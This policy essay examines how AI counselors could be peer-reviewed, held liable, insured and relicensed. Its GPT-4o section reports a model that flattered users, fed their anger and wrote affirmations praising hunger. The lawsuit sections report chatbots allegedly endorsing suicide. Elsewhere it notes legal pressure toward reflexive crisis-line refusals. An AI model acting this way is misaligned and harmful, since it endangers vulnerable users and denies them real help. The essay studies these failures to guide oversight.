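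Software is easier to monitor than people in one way. A psychologist usually works at one or two places, but hundreds of clinics can use the same version of an AI counselor and pool their data. Each clinic would still need some evidence of its own, as the Joint Commission requires for physicians, because a problem that affected only Spanish-speaking teenagers at one clinic could disappear in the pooled average.

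### Who are an AI counselor's peers?

The Joint Commission expects someone with "essentially equal qualifications" to review the quality of a practitioner's work. No person has qualifications equal to an AI counselor's, so several kinds of reviewers would have to share the job.

Clinicians are the best judges of whether a reply was good for the client, but they are less able to tell whether a bad reply came from the model, its instructions or a filter, or how often it would happen again. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, suggest training some physicians to specialize in AI, so that they can evaluate tests and notice when performance declines. A clinic could get much of the benefit sooner by pairing a psychologist with an engineer.

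Rival developers know where AI counselors tend to fail and have a motive to look hard for faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate the faults they find, or to go easy on a competitor who will later review them. It would be safer to let rivals submit difficult test cases and have someone else judge the replies.

Independent auditors avoid that conflict, but a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A regulator could instead collect the fee from the company and assign the auditor. The auditor would still need clinicians to read transcripts, since a firm good at checking records may know little about therapy.

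### AI models as reviewers

Only another AI model could read every transcript from a popular AI counselor. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) reports a test of AI scoring on 195 practice sessions from three training programs. German medical and teaching students counseled people playing patients or parents, and experts rated the students. Three small AI models, one of them used twice with different questions, scored each transcript on skills such as empathy and structure. Hallmen and André then combined those scores with some data on voice and facial expression to predict the experts' overall ratings.

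The predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would mean ranking the sessions in the same order. Using the transcripts alone gave almost the same result. When predicting one program's ratings, the system had learned only from the other two programs, although one expert had rated students in both medical programs. Experts in the two medical programs agreed more closely, at around 0.8 on a somewhat different measure. A correlation of 0.53 is good enough to help decide which transcripts a clinician should read first, but not to decide whether a system keeps its privileges. Most students received middling ratings, so the study provides little evidence about how well AI would recognize rare and dangerous counseling.

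*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that AI judges' correlations with experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and open-ended counseling tended to be near the low end. In *TherapyGym* (2026), an AI judge reached 0.56 when rating therapists' skills. That is close to the reliability of human raters, which was only 0.59 in an early study of the same rating scale.

High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and two experts agreed on whether a counselor's reply was harmful in 78 to 87 percent of cases, but after correction for chance, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39. If most replies belong in one category, two reviewers will often agree without much skill.

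AI judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the AI judge gave lower safety scores than clinicians, by almost a point on average. The choice of judge can also change the result. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), two leading models rated the same replies for therapeutic appropriateness. One gave an average of 0.52 and the other 0.90, apparently because the first penalized departures from the treatment method and the second rewarded warmth.

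A developer who could choose the AI judge could therefore pick one that gives a favorable score. The regulator or clinic should choose the judge, compare its ratings with those of their own clinicians, and repeat the comparison whenever the judge changes. Using several models can help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which panels of three or more models did better than single judges. But models can all miss the same problems, and clinicians are hardest to replace when judging safety. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), an AI judge agreed well with clinicians on which reply was better overall, but on safety it agreed with individual clinicians less than they agreed with each other.

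### Replaying a case

Reviewers of a human counselor's case usually depend on the counselor's notes. With an AI counselor, they have the full transcript and can run the case again. If a client wrote that she had stopped taking her medication and the AI congratulated her, reviewers could restore the same version of the AI, give it the conversation up to that point and collect 1,000 replies. Three bad replies would suggest a rare lapse, while 400 would suggest a serious fault. Reviewers could then change one instruction and see whether the number of bad replies fell.

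Replaying a session only works if someone has kept the version of the model that was used. If a clinic's AI counselor runs on another company's model, that company may have withdrawn it. A replay also becomes less realistic after the first new reply, because the client might have answered that reply differently.

Replays could make blame less important when reviewing an AI counselor's mistakes. A committee reviewing a human counselor's mistake has to ask whether the counselor was careless, and the counselor has reason to be defensive. An AI counselor has no career at stake, but its developer could lose sales, so the developer shouldn't run the replay alone.

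### Whose conversations are they?

Full transcripts are useful to reviewers because they contain everything said in a session, which can include affairs, crimes and the names of relatives. Federal health privacy law generally lets a clinic use its records to check quality without asking each client for permission again. The law gives extra protection to a therapist's private notes if the therapist keeps them apart from the main record. An AI counselor's transcript probably doesn't count as private notes, so a word-for-word record of a session could have less protection than a therapist's private summary of one.

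Even with names removed from a transcript, a reviewer in a small town may recognize the bus driver whose son died last spring. A clinic could send such transcripts to reviewers elsewhere, limit who may open them and record every access. Hallmen and André used models that an institution can run on its own computers, so it could use an AI judge without sending the conversations to an outside company.

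Confidential peer review can also leave other clinics unaware that an AI counselor is unsafe. When a hospital quietly restricts a surgeon, the risk remains mostly at places where that surgeon works, but hundreds of clinics may keep using the same version of an AI counselor after one clinic quietly switches it off for encouraging self-harm. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend reporting AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially, for example to Patient Safety Organizations, which collect such reports under federal legal protection. It makes sense for these reports to hide the clinic and the client, but other clinics would need the product's name and version. A serious failure also seems too important for reporting to be voluntary.

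### When there is no institution

All these checks depend on a clinic that has chosen the AI counselor and is responsible for the people who use it. A counseling app that people download at home has no such clinic, and federal health privacy law usually doesn't cover it. The developer may hire clinicians to read transcripts, as Slingshot did for Ash, but the developer decides what they read and whether to publish their findings.

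A regulator could require such a company to pay for an outside review body. The body would choose the transcripts itself, ask users for outcome scores and be able to suspend a function. Users could refuse to share their conversations, though those who refused might well have the most serious problems.

General-purpose chatbots are harder still to monitor. To find the conversations in which people seek emotional support, a company would have to scan everyone's chats. Reviewers could avoid much of this scanning by posing as clients on the live product, at unannounced times and from ordinary accounts. They would miss problems that develop over months, but they could check the version the public was using without reading anyone's private conversations.

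## Malpractice liability and insurance

A client injured by a counselor usually has to sue for malpractice, claiming that the counselor was negligent, to recover costs such as hospital bills. A peer review committee can restrict the counselor's work but can't compensate the client. People harmed after talking to chatbots have also begun to sue, mostly arguing that the chatbot is a defective product.

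### A claim against a therapist

Suppose a licensed counselor treats a 29-year-old woman by text message. One night she writes that she has been saving pills and sees no reason to wait. The counselor answers, "Only you can know when you've had enough," and suggests discussing it next week. She overdoses that night and survives with permanent liver damage.

To win a malpractice suit, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. Duty is easy to prove, because a therapist who accepts a client owes that client professional care. A counselor breaches that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done. The standard doesn't require a good outcome, so a counselor who asked a suicidal client about her pills, arranged for someone to stay with her and called for help could still lose her to suicide without having been negligent.

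Jurors don't know what competent counselors do, so each side hires expert witnesses to tell them. The client's expert would probably say that any competent counselor would have asked directly about suicide and tried to get the pills out of reach. The defense would have trouble finding an expert to support this reply. In less obvious cases, two honest experts may disagree about how much danger a client was in, as the clinicians who rated K-Bench's simulated clients often did.

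The client must then show that a competent reply would probably have prevented the overdose. Courts used to treat suicide as an independent act for which nobody else was liable. Many now make an exception for therapists and hospitals whose job included preventing it. Damages cover medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. In suits against licensed health care providers, California caps damages for suffering at $470,000 in 2026, or $650,000 if the patient died.

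If the counselor was an associate at a clinic, the client could also sue the clinic, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. She could sue the supervisor for poor supervision too, for example if the supervisor had read about earlier hints that she was suicidal and done nothing.

Insurance pays most successful claims. A typical counselor's policy covers up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, costs a few hundred dollars annually and provides a lawyer. Insurance protects clients of counselors who have no savings, but it also means counselors rarely pay for their own mistakes. The counselor still faces years of litigation, and any payment is recorded in the national data bank that hospitals search before hiring.

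### Secrets and threats

Therapists must keep what clients tell them confidential, but in many states they must also act if a client threatens to hurt someone. The duty to act comes from a killing in 1969. A student at the University of California told a campus psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly held the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a client's intended victim. A California therapist can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about a serious threat.

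Chatbots can promise confidentiality that no one is bound to keep. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it said that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company later put its users' conversations up for sale.

Courts are also starting to consider whether chatbot companies must protect third parties. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, a California judge ordered the company in April 2026 to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg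 Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Blocking an account is a much smaller step than calling the police, and a company can reverse a mistaken block.

A duty to warn would be hard to apply to a chatbot with millions of users. Suppose 100 of 10 million users are planning an attack, and a safety filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The filter would flag about 10,000 harmless people, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. A person would have to read each flagged conversation before anyone called the police.

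### Does the threat of a suit improve care?

Most of the evidence on whether malpractice liability improves care comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. In a 2020 JAMA article, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice risk and quality of care. Of the 20 studies that measured mortality outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between mortality and the risk of being sued, and 5 found limited evidence of one.

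The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty couldn't sue but their family members could. When patients couldn't sue, they received about 5 percent less intensive hospital care, with no measurable harm to their health. Some care that doctors provide to avoid lawsuits therefore seems to do patients little good.

One reason for the weak effect may be that few injured patients sue. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Therapy clients may be even less likely to sue, because a trial would expose their private lives.

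In the study most relevant to counseling, published in 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without laws that require therapists to warn potential victims of violence, and estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5 percent. Clients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous clients. A comparison of states can't rule out other causes, but the result is a reason to be careful about imposing the same duty on AI counselors.

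These studies mostly compare higher and lower levels of legal risk, so they don't show what would happen if nobody could sue. They do suggest that the better argument for malpractice law is that it compensates people who have been hurt.

### The same reply from an AI counselor

If an AI counselor had told the woman that only she could know when she'd had enough, she would have to sue the company behind it, since software can't be a defendant or own anything. She could try several legal theories:

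| Theory | Her argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company didn't properly test how the system answers people in crisis | Showing that the company owed her a duty of care |
| Defective product | A safer design was available and would have prevented the injury | A court may see the chatbot as a service, or its replies as protected speech |
| Failure to warn | The company knew about the danger and didn't tell users | A person in crisis might ignore a warning |
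| Deceptive claims | The app presented itself as a therapist | Many products never make that claim |
| Unlicensed practice | The system did a therapist's work without a license | The missing license didn't itself cause the injury |

A chatbot maker sued for negligence could cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), in which the California Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. The comparison is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, though the pastors weren't selling a product. It is much less plausible for an app sold as a treatment for depression.

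A claim of defective design doesn't require proof that the company was careless. In California, once the client shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But product liability traditionally covers tangible products and excludes services. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as undecided about whether to extend it to social media features, and chatbots raise much the same question.

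If an AI counselor is at fault, the client's expert could replay the conversation, as peer reviewers might, and show that changing one instruction made nearly all the replies safe. A malpractice case against a human counselor has no such evidence. The replay still wouldn't prove that a safe reply would have stopped the overdose, because nobody can test how the client would have responded to it.

A license would matter most for the last theory in the table, negligence per se, under which courts sometimes treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself. The parents of a woman with epilepsy made a related argument in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

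In 1926 New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license didn't prove that he had treated a patient negligently. The state legislature later changed this rule for medicine. A law on AI counselors could likewise specify whether an injured client may use the lack of a license to prove negligence.

### The chatbot cases so far

In the first major case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been in what he saw as a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The company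 settled this and several similar cases in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the boy's death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide.

In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blamed ChatGPT for his suicide and claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a safer design was available. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than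 100 times.

In February 2026 a California court placed Raine and eleven other cases against OpenAI before a single judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 and four included claims of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same points twelve times, but it does not decide whether their claims are valid.

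Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. In a federal case, his estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide, while a separate case in state court concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case until the state case ended, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

More suits followed. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). His case resembles the example above because he survived and can testify about how the replies affected him. In October, the plaintiffs' law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the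 same week.

Companies also have reason to worry about a jury verdict from outside AI. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. Lawyers can now point chatbot companies to a jury that blamed software design for psychological harm.

### Whose standard of care?

A court could compare an AI counselor with a competent therapist or with other AI counselors. The second comparison would be a weak test while the industry is new, and courts have rejected the defense that a company merely followed industry custom. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs didn't carry them. The court reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

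The therapist's standard is better for a product offered as therapy, but it should be looser where an AI counselor can do less than a therapist and stricter where it can do more. An AI counselor can't see that a client has stopped washing. But it can search six months of messages in a second, so if it missed that she once mentioned saving pills, the failure would be harder to excuse than a therapist's. The performance of other systems would be useful evidence of what was possible.

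The choice of liability standard matters most when a good system makes a rare mistake. A therapist who sends one terrible reply after 20 excellent years is still liable for that reply. A company might argue that it wasn't negligent because it tested its system thoroughly and serious failures occur only once in 10,000 conversations, but the client's injury is the same either way. A company that sells therapy should probably have to pay whenever its system gives a reply for which a therapist would be liable. It can spread the cost over all its users, which the injured client can't do.

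A therapist's full standard of care would be too broad for a general-purpose chatbot, which hasn't taken on anyone's treatment. A court could still expect the chatbot to recognize when a user plainly mentions suicide and to avoid encouraging it. If the chatbot claims to be a psychologist, there is a good argument for holding its maker to a psychologist's standard, because the law generally holds people to the skills they claim to have.

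### Dividing liability between clinicians and companies

Bressman and colleagues, who propose licensing AI models, would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable when the AI has a restricted license or performs riskier functions. Liability would move to the developer as the AI gains autonomy, according to the comparison table from Penn LDI.

Holding the supervising clinician liable for an AI counselor's mistakes makes sense if the clinician can realistically catch them. But it could also give developers an incentive to keep a clinician nominally in charge just to absorb the blame. A fairer rule would make clinicians liable for mistakes they had a real chance to catch, and developers liable for faults in the system at every level of autonomy. The client could collect the full amount from either, and the two would then settle their shares.

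Clinicians tend to agree that organizations should carry more of the responsibility. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers about hypothetical cases in which an AI's prescribing decision harmed a patient. They assigned more responsibility to health systems, regulators and AI companies than to individuals, but accepted more themselves when the AI had passed the case to a clinician for review. Clinicians have an obvious interest in placing responsibility on organizations, but doing so also matches who controls the decision.

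A clinician may also risk liability for overruling a good system. Hashimoto and colleagues ask whether a surgeon would be negligent for following a flawed AI recommendation, or for ignoring one that might have been better. A supervisor who replaced an AI counselor's good reply with a worse one could face the second kind of claim.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed with Doctronic that the state's licensing division would not enforce certain rules against clinicians who are merely named as the prescriber on the AI's prescription renewals and don't deal with the patient. But patients keep every legal remedy they had before, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources," but its general terms set no minimum amount of insurance. When the pilot began, Doctronic said it had bought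 a malpractice policy covering the AI.

Licensing could also reduce what an injured client receives. California caps damages for pain and suffering in claims against licensed health care providers. A software company can't normally use this cap, but one with a practitioner's license might argue that it can. Legislators who don't want the cap to cover these companies should exclude them in the licensing law.

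### What a lawsuit does to a company

A counselor who has been sued may lose sleep, lose referrals or leave the profession. An AI system has no income, reputation or career to lose, so any deterrent has to act on the company and the people who run it.

After one lawsuit, a developer can change its system for every user, while a lawsuit against a counselor mainly changes that counselor's practice. But a company can also calculate that paying damages is cheaper than preventing injuries. Suppose that hiring clinicians to answer alerts overnight would cost $2 million a year and prevent ten serious injuries, and that the company would owe $1 million for each injury if the client sued and won. If all ten clients won, the company would save $8 million by hiring the clinicians. If only one did, it would save $1 million by not hiring them. At least two of the ten would have to win for the avoided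 damages to cover the clinicians' cost, and that 20 percent is far above the share of injured hospital patients in New York who even filed a claim.

The threat of lawsuits, like a badly designed test, could encourage a company to have its AI counselor give a crisis number and end the conversation, because that would look good in court. A licensing test that penalized unhelpful refusals would reduce this incentive.

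### When the company runs out of money

Another lawsuit does little to deter a bankrupt company. Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds."

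The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. So even a company that rarely harms anyone could run out of money before an injured user wins a case.

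Bankruptcy puts most lawsuits against a company on hold. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first, while injured users usually wait with the other ordinary creditors. Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally makes it hard for people with old claims to pursue the new owner.

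Character.ai announced the winning bids on December 2. An investment firm's newly formed company bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bid for the platform includes only $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and one large wrongful death verdict could exceed that amount. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the platform will keep operating under its new owner.

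If a counselor goes bankrupt, the malpractice insurer can still pay the client, and the licensing board can still discipline the counselor. After a sale like this one, the chatbot can keep talking to millions of people while those it has already harmed wait for a share of its former owner's remaining assets.

### Insurance or a bond

A license could therefore require proof that the company can pay damages. California already requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can cover $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own funds. A bond is a promise by another firm, usually an insurer, to pay up to a set amount if the company doesn't.

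The amount of insurance required should grow with the number of users. An AI counselor that holds a million conversations a year and fails seriously in one of every 10,000 would have 100 serious failures a year. If five of those led to successful claims of $2 million each, the company would owe $10 million. A human counselor's usual policy, which pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, would cover less than a third of that.

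Insurance for AI counselors may be hard to get. Insurers are used to mistakes that happen independently, but one faulty version of an AI counselor could injure hundreds of people in the same week. In 2025, several large insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, began to offer cover for losses caused by poorly performing AI tools, including chatbots.

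A clinic that uses an AI counselor should read its insurance policies closely. Its malpractice policy may cover its therapists' decisions but not the AI's replies, while its general liability policy may exclude both professional services and AI. If the developer's contract also makes the clinic responsible for claims, the clinic could end up paying for a fault it couldn't have found.

Requiring insurance would also give insurers, not just regulators, a reason to inspect an AI counselor. An insurer could charge more for one that had failed a crisis test, or refuse to cover a new version until the company had tested it. But insurers have little reason to look for harms that are unlikely to lead to payments. For example, a client who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot and stops seeing friends is unlikely to sue.

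Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, but people often sue a year or more after the injury. If a company failed and stopped paying its premiums, recent victims could be left without compensation. The license should require the company to pay in advance for several years of coverage after it closes, since it won't have the money later.

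## Continuing education, renewal and revocation

Licenses expire so that a board can check again on people it approved years ago. A California counselor passes that check by paying a fee and signing a statement that they have taken 36 hours of courses in the past two years. Unlike a human counselor, an AI counselor can change overnight in ways its maker didn't intend, so checking it every two years would miss a great deal.

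### What renewal requires, and whether it helps

Under the rules in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Continuing Education (CE)*, counselors mostly choose their own courses and can earn up to 18 of the 36 required hours by teaching. The Board sees proof of the courses only if it audits the licensee. Associates need three hours a year, all in law and ethics. Nobody tests what they learned or watches a session. Many physicians take periodic tests, but these keep a specialty certificate current rather than the license.

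Supervisors of newcomers must take courses too. The Board began auditing them in December 2025. Beaver and colleagues report that by June 2026, 28 of the 173 supervisors with completed audits (about one in six) had failed, some only because they didn't answer the Board's letter.

The best evidence on whether courses help comes from Cochrane's 2021 review *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, which covers 215 randomized trials with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. Compared with no meeting, educational meetings increased compliance with recommended practice by an average of 6.8 percentage points, with a median of 4. Doctors who followed a guideline with 50 of every 100 patients before such a meeting would follow it with roughly 54 to 57 afterward.

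Patients gained less from the meetings. Their outcomes improved by 3.3 points on average, but the median improvement was only 0.1, so half of the comparisons found little or no benefit. Studies with a high risk of bias tended to find larger effects on both professionals and patients. *Effective in-service training design and delivery* summarizes an earlier meta-analysis of 31 studies, which found a medium effect on physicians' knowledge but only a small one on their performance and patients' outcomes.

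Mandatory hours probably achieve less than the meetings in these trials. Researchers usually designed each meeting around a practice that needed improving, while a counselor may pick whichever course is cheap and convenient. Psychotherapy Bulletin points out that credits measure attendance, not any effect on therapists or patients. More demanding training looks better. A review summarized by the Society of Clinical Psychology found that programs with many hours of training, consultation and feedback consistently made therapists more competent but were expensive.

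A regulator can base renewal of an AI counselor's certification on direct measures of performance instead of course attendance. The regulator can test this year's version and last year's on the same 500 simulated clients, which would be impractical with a human counselor.

### How often and how fast boards act

In the year ending June 2025, California's counselor board issued 44 final disciplinary orders, against about 134,000 active licenses and registrations. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *2024–2025 Annual Report* lists 7 revocations, 12 surrendered licenses, 24 probations and one public reprimand. Another 51 people completed probation that year, and 21 lost or gave up their licenses while on probation.

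The average case took 441 days from complaint to discipline. *Executive Officer Report* (Sodergren, 2025) puts the average Board investigation at 55 days and the average time at the Attorney General's office, which prosecutes the cases, at 342. The accused person can usually keep seeing clients in the meantime. The Board sought no emergency suspensions that year, though it requested two in the spring of 2026, both in cases involving criminal convictions. Complaints against physicians also move slowly, with the Medical Board of California's complaint unit alone taking an average of 155 days to process them (*Enforcement Program Summary*, 2025).

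Some delay is reasonable, because revocation takes away a person's livelihood and a false accusation can ruin a career. But differences between states suggest that some boards try harder than others. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted revocations, suspensions and other actions that clearly limited a physician's practice. The national rate was 0.81 per 1,000 physicians a year. Ohio's was 1.82 and neighboring Indiana's was 0.17. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to differ enough between the two states to explain that gap, though a high rate doesn't prove that a board is disciplining the right people.

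Oshel and Steinbrook did not count probation as a serious action because they considered most of its conditions unenforceable. By roughly their definition, California's counselor board took 0.14 serious actions per 1,000 licensees, or 0.30 counting the 21 people who lost or gave up a license while on probation.

Boards also discipline people for offenses that are easy to prove. ASPPB (2026), the association of psychology boards in the United States and Canada, counted 158 disciplinary actions against psychologists in 2025, including 12 revocations. ASPPB (2025) reported that the most common reason for discipline in 2024 was failing to meet continuing education or competency requirements, with 13 cases, compared with 11 for negligence.

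A practitioner disciplined in one state could once move to another and start again. Since 1990, licensing boards and hospitals have had to report serious actions against practitioners to the National Practitioner Data Bank, and boards must do so within 30 days. Hospitals must search the data bank again every two years after appointing someone, but the public can't use it to look up individual practitioners.

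A similar register for AI counselors should be open to everyone, because a product has no privacy to protect and many of its users have no hospital to search the register for them. It should also be faster, since even a 30-day delay would be too long for software that hundreds of clinics may share.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind most of their conversations. Within three days, the company could tell something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

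About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1 percent of them wanted emotional support, that would be five million people, more than all of California's counselors could see in a week.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. Developers train a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well, and OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People often prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the score that had kept sycophancy in check.

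OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although its written rules for model behavior discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

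Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In one exchange from that period, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, ChatGPT replied with lines that praised "the clean burn of hunger." One reply doesn't prove that the update caused this behavior, since the older version might have answered the same way. But the request would have made a good test, which any clinician who treats eating disorders could have written in advance and OpenAI could have given to both versions.

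Comparing a new version of an AI counselor with the old one takes many test conversations. Suppose the old version endorses a client's harmful belief in 2 percent of conversations and the new one does so in 6 percent. In 50 conversations with each, a tester would expect one bad reply from the old version and three from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 each, the tester would expect 10 and 30, and would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

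Retesting would have helped only if it had included a test for sycophancy, so a regulator that repeated last year's tests could have missed the problem just as OpenAI did. It would therefore be wise to let clinicians' doubts delay a release even when the scores look good. Users' approval is an especially poor guide in counseling, because a client may dislike the question they most need to hear.

### What exactly has the license?

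Suppose a small company sells an anxiety app that runs on another company's model. If the model's maker changes the model without changing its name, the app may begin to flatter its clients even though the small company changed nothing. Penn LDI notes that nobody is clearly accountable to a regulator for products built this way.

The better choice is to license the system for use by a named company and to list the versions that the license covers. The company that deals with clients would then be responsible for the whole system, including parts it buys from others. Licensing only the base model would make its maker responsible for a product it may never have seen, while licensing the app regardless of what it contains would let the company that runs it replace the model and keep the license.

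A regulator would need to identify each listed version exactly. For the instructions, filters and other files that the company holds, the regulator could record a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly change. The company can't compute a hash for a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so it would need a dated version of the model and a contract in which the supplier promised not to alter that version and to give several months' notice before withdrawing it.

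The company could also check for unannounced changes by sending the same few hundred test messages to the system every day. A model's replies vary by chance, so one odd reply would mean little, but a sudden rise in agreement with harmful statements would be a reason to call the supplier.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The same version of an AI counselor can therefore treat two clients differently if it has six months of history with one of them. Those memories are confidential records and not part of the version, but testers should simulate clients with long histories as well as new ones.

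### When to test again

Regulators could require tests on a fixed schedule, after each significant change, or under a plan that they approve in advance. Bressman and colleagues want annual retests. But GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, and an annual test would almost certainly have missed the April update, which was released and withdrawn in less than a week.

Testing before every significant change would catch more problems, but repeating the whole supervised pilot each time would cost too much. In the illustrative scheme described earlier, reading the stage 2 conversations took two clinicians about a year. Doing the same for five updates would take ten clinicians about a year, and the developer might put off useful repairs to avoid the expense.

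The FDA has a compromise for medical devices called a predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorized these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on using them for AI two years later. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Mahajan and Bates want specialists in clinical AI to be able to manage updates under such plans.

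| Rule | What would have happened to the April 2025 update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual retest | Probably nothing, because it lasted less than a week | Clients use most new versions before anyone outside the company tests them |
| Retest after each significant change | A delay, and rejection if the tests covered sycophancy | Slows down repairs, and someone must decide what is significant |
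| Approved change plan | A new application, unless the plan allowed training on users' ratings | Nobody can predict every effect of retraining a language model |

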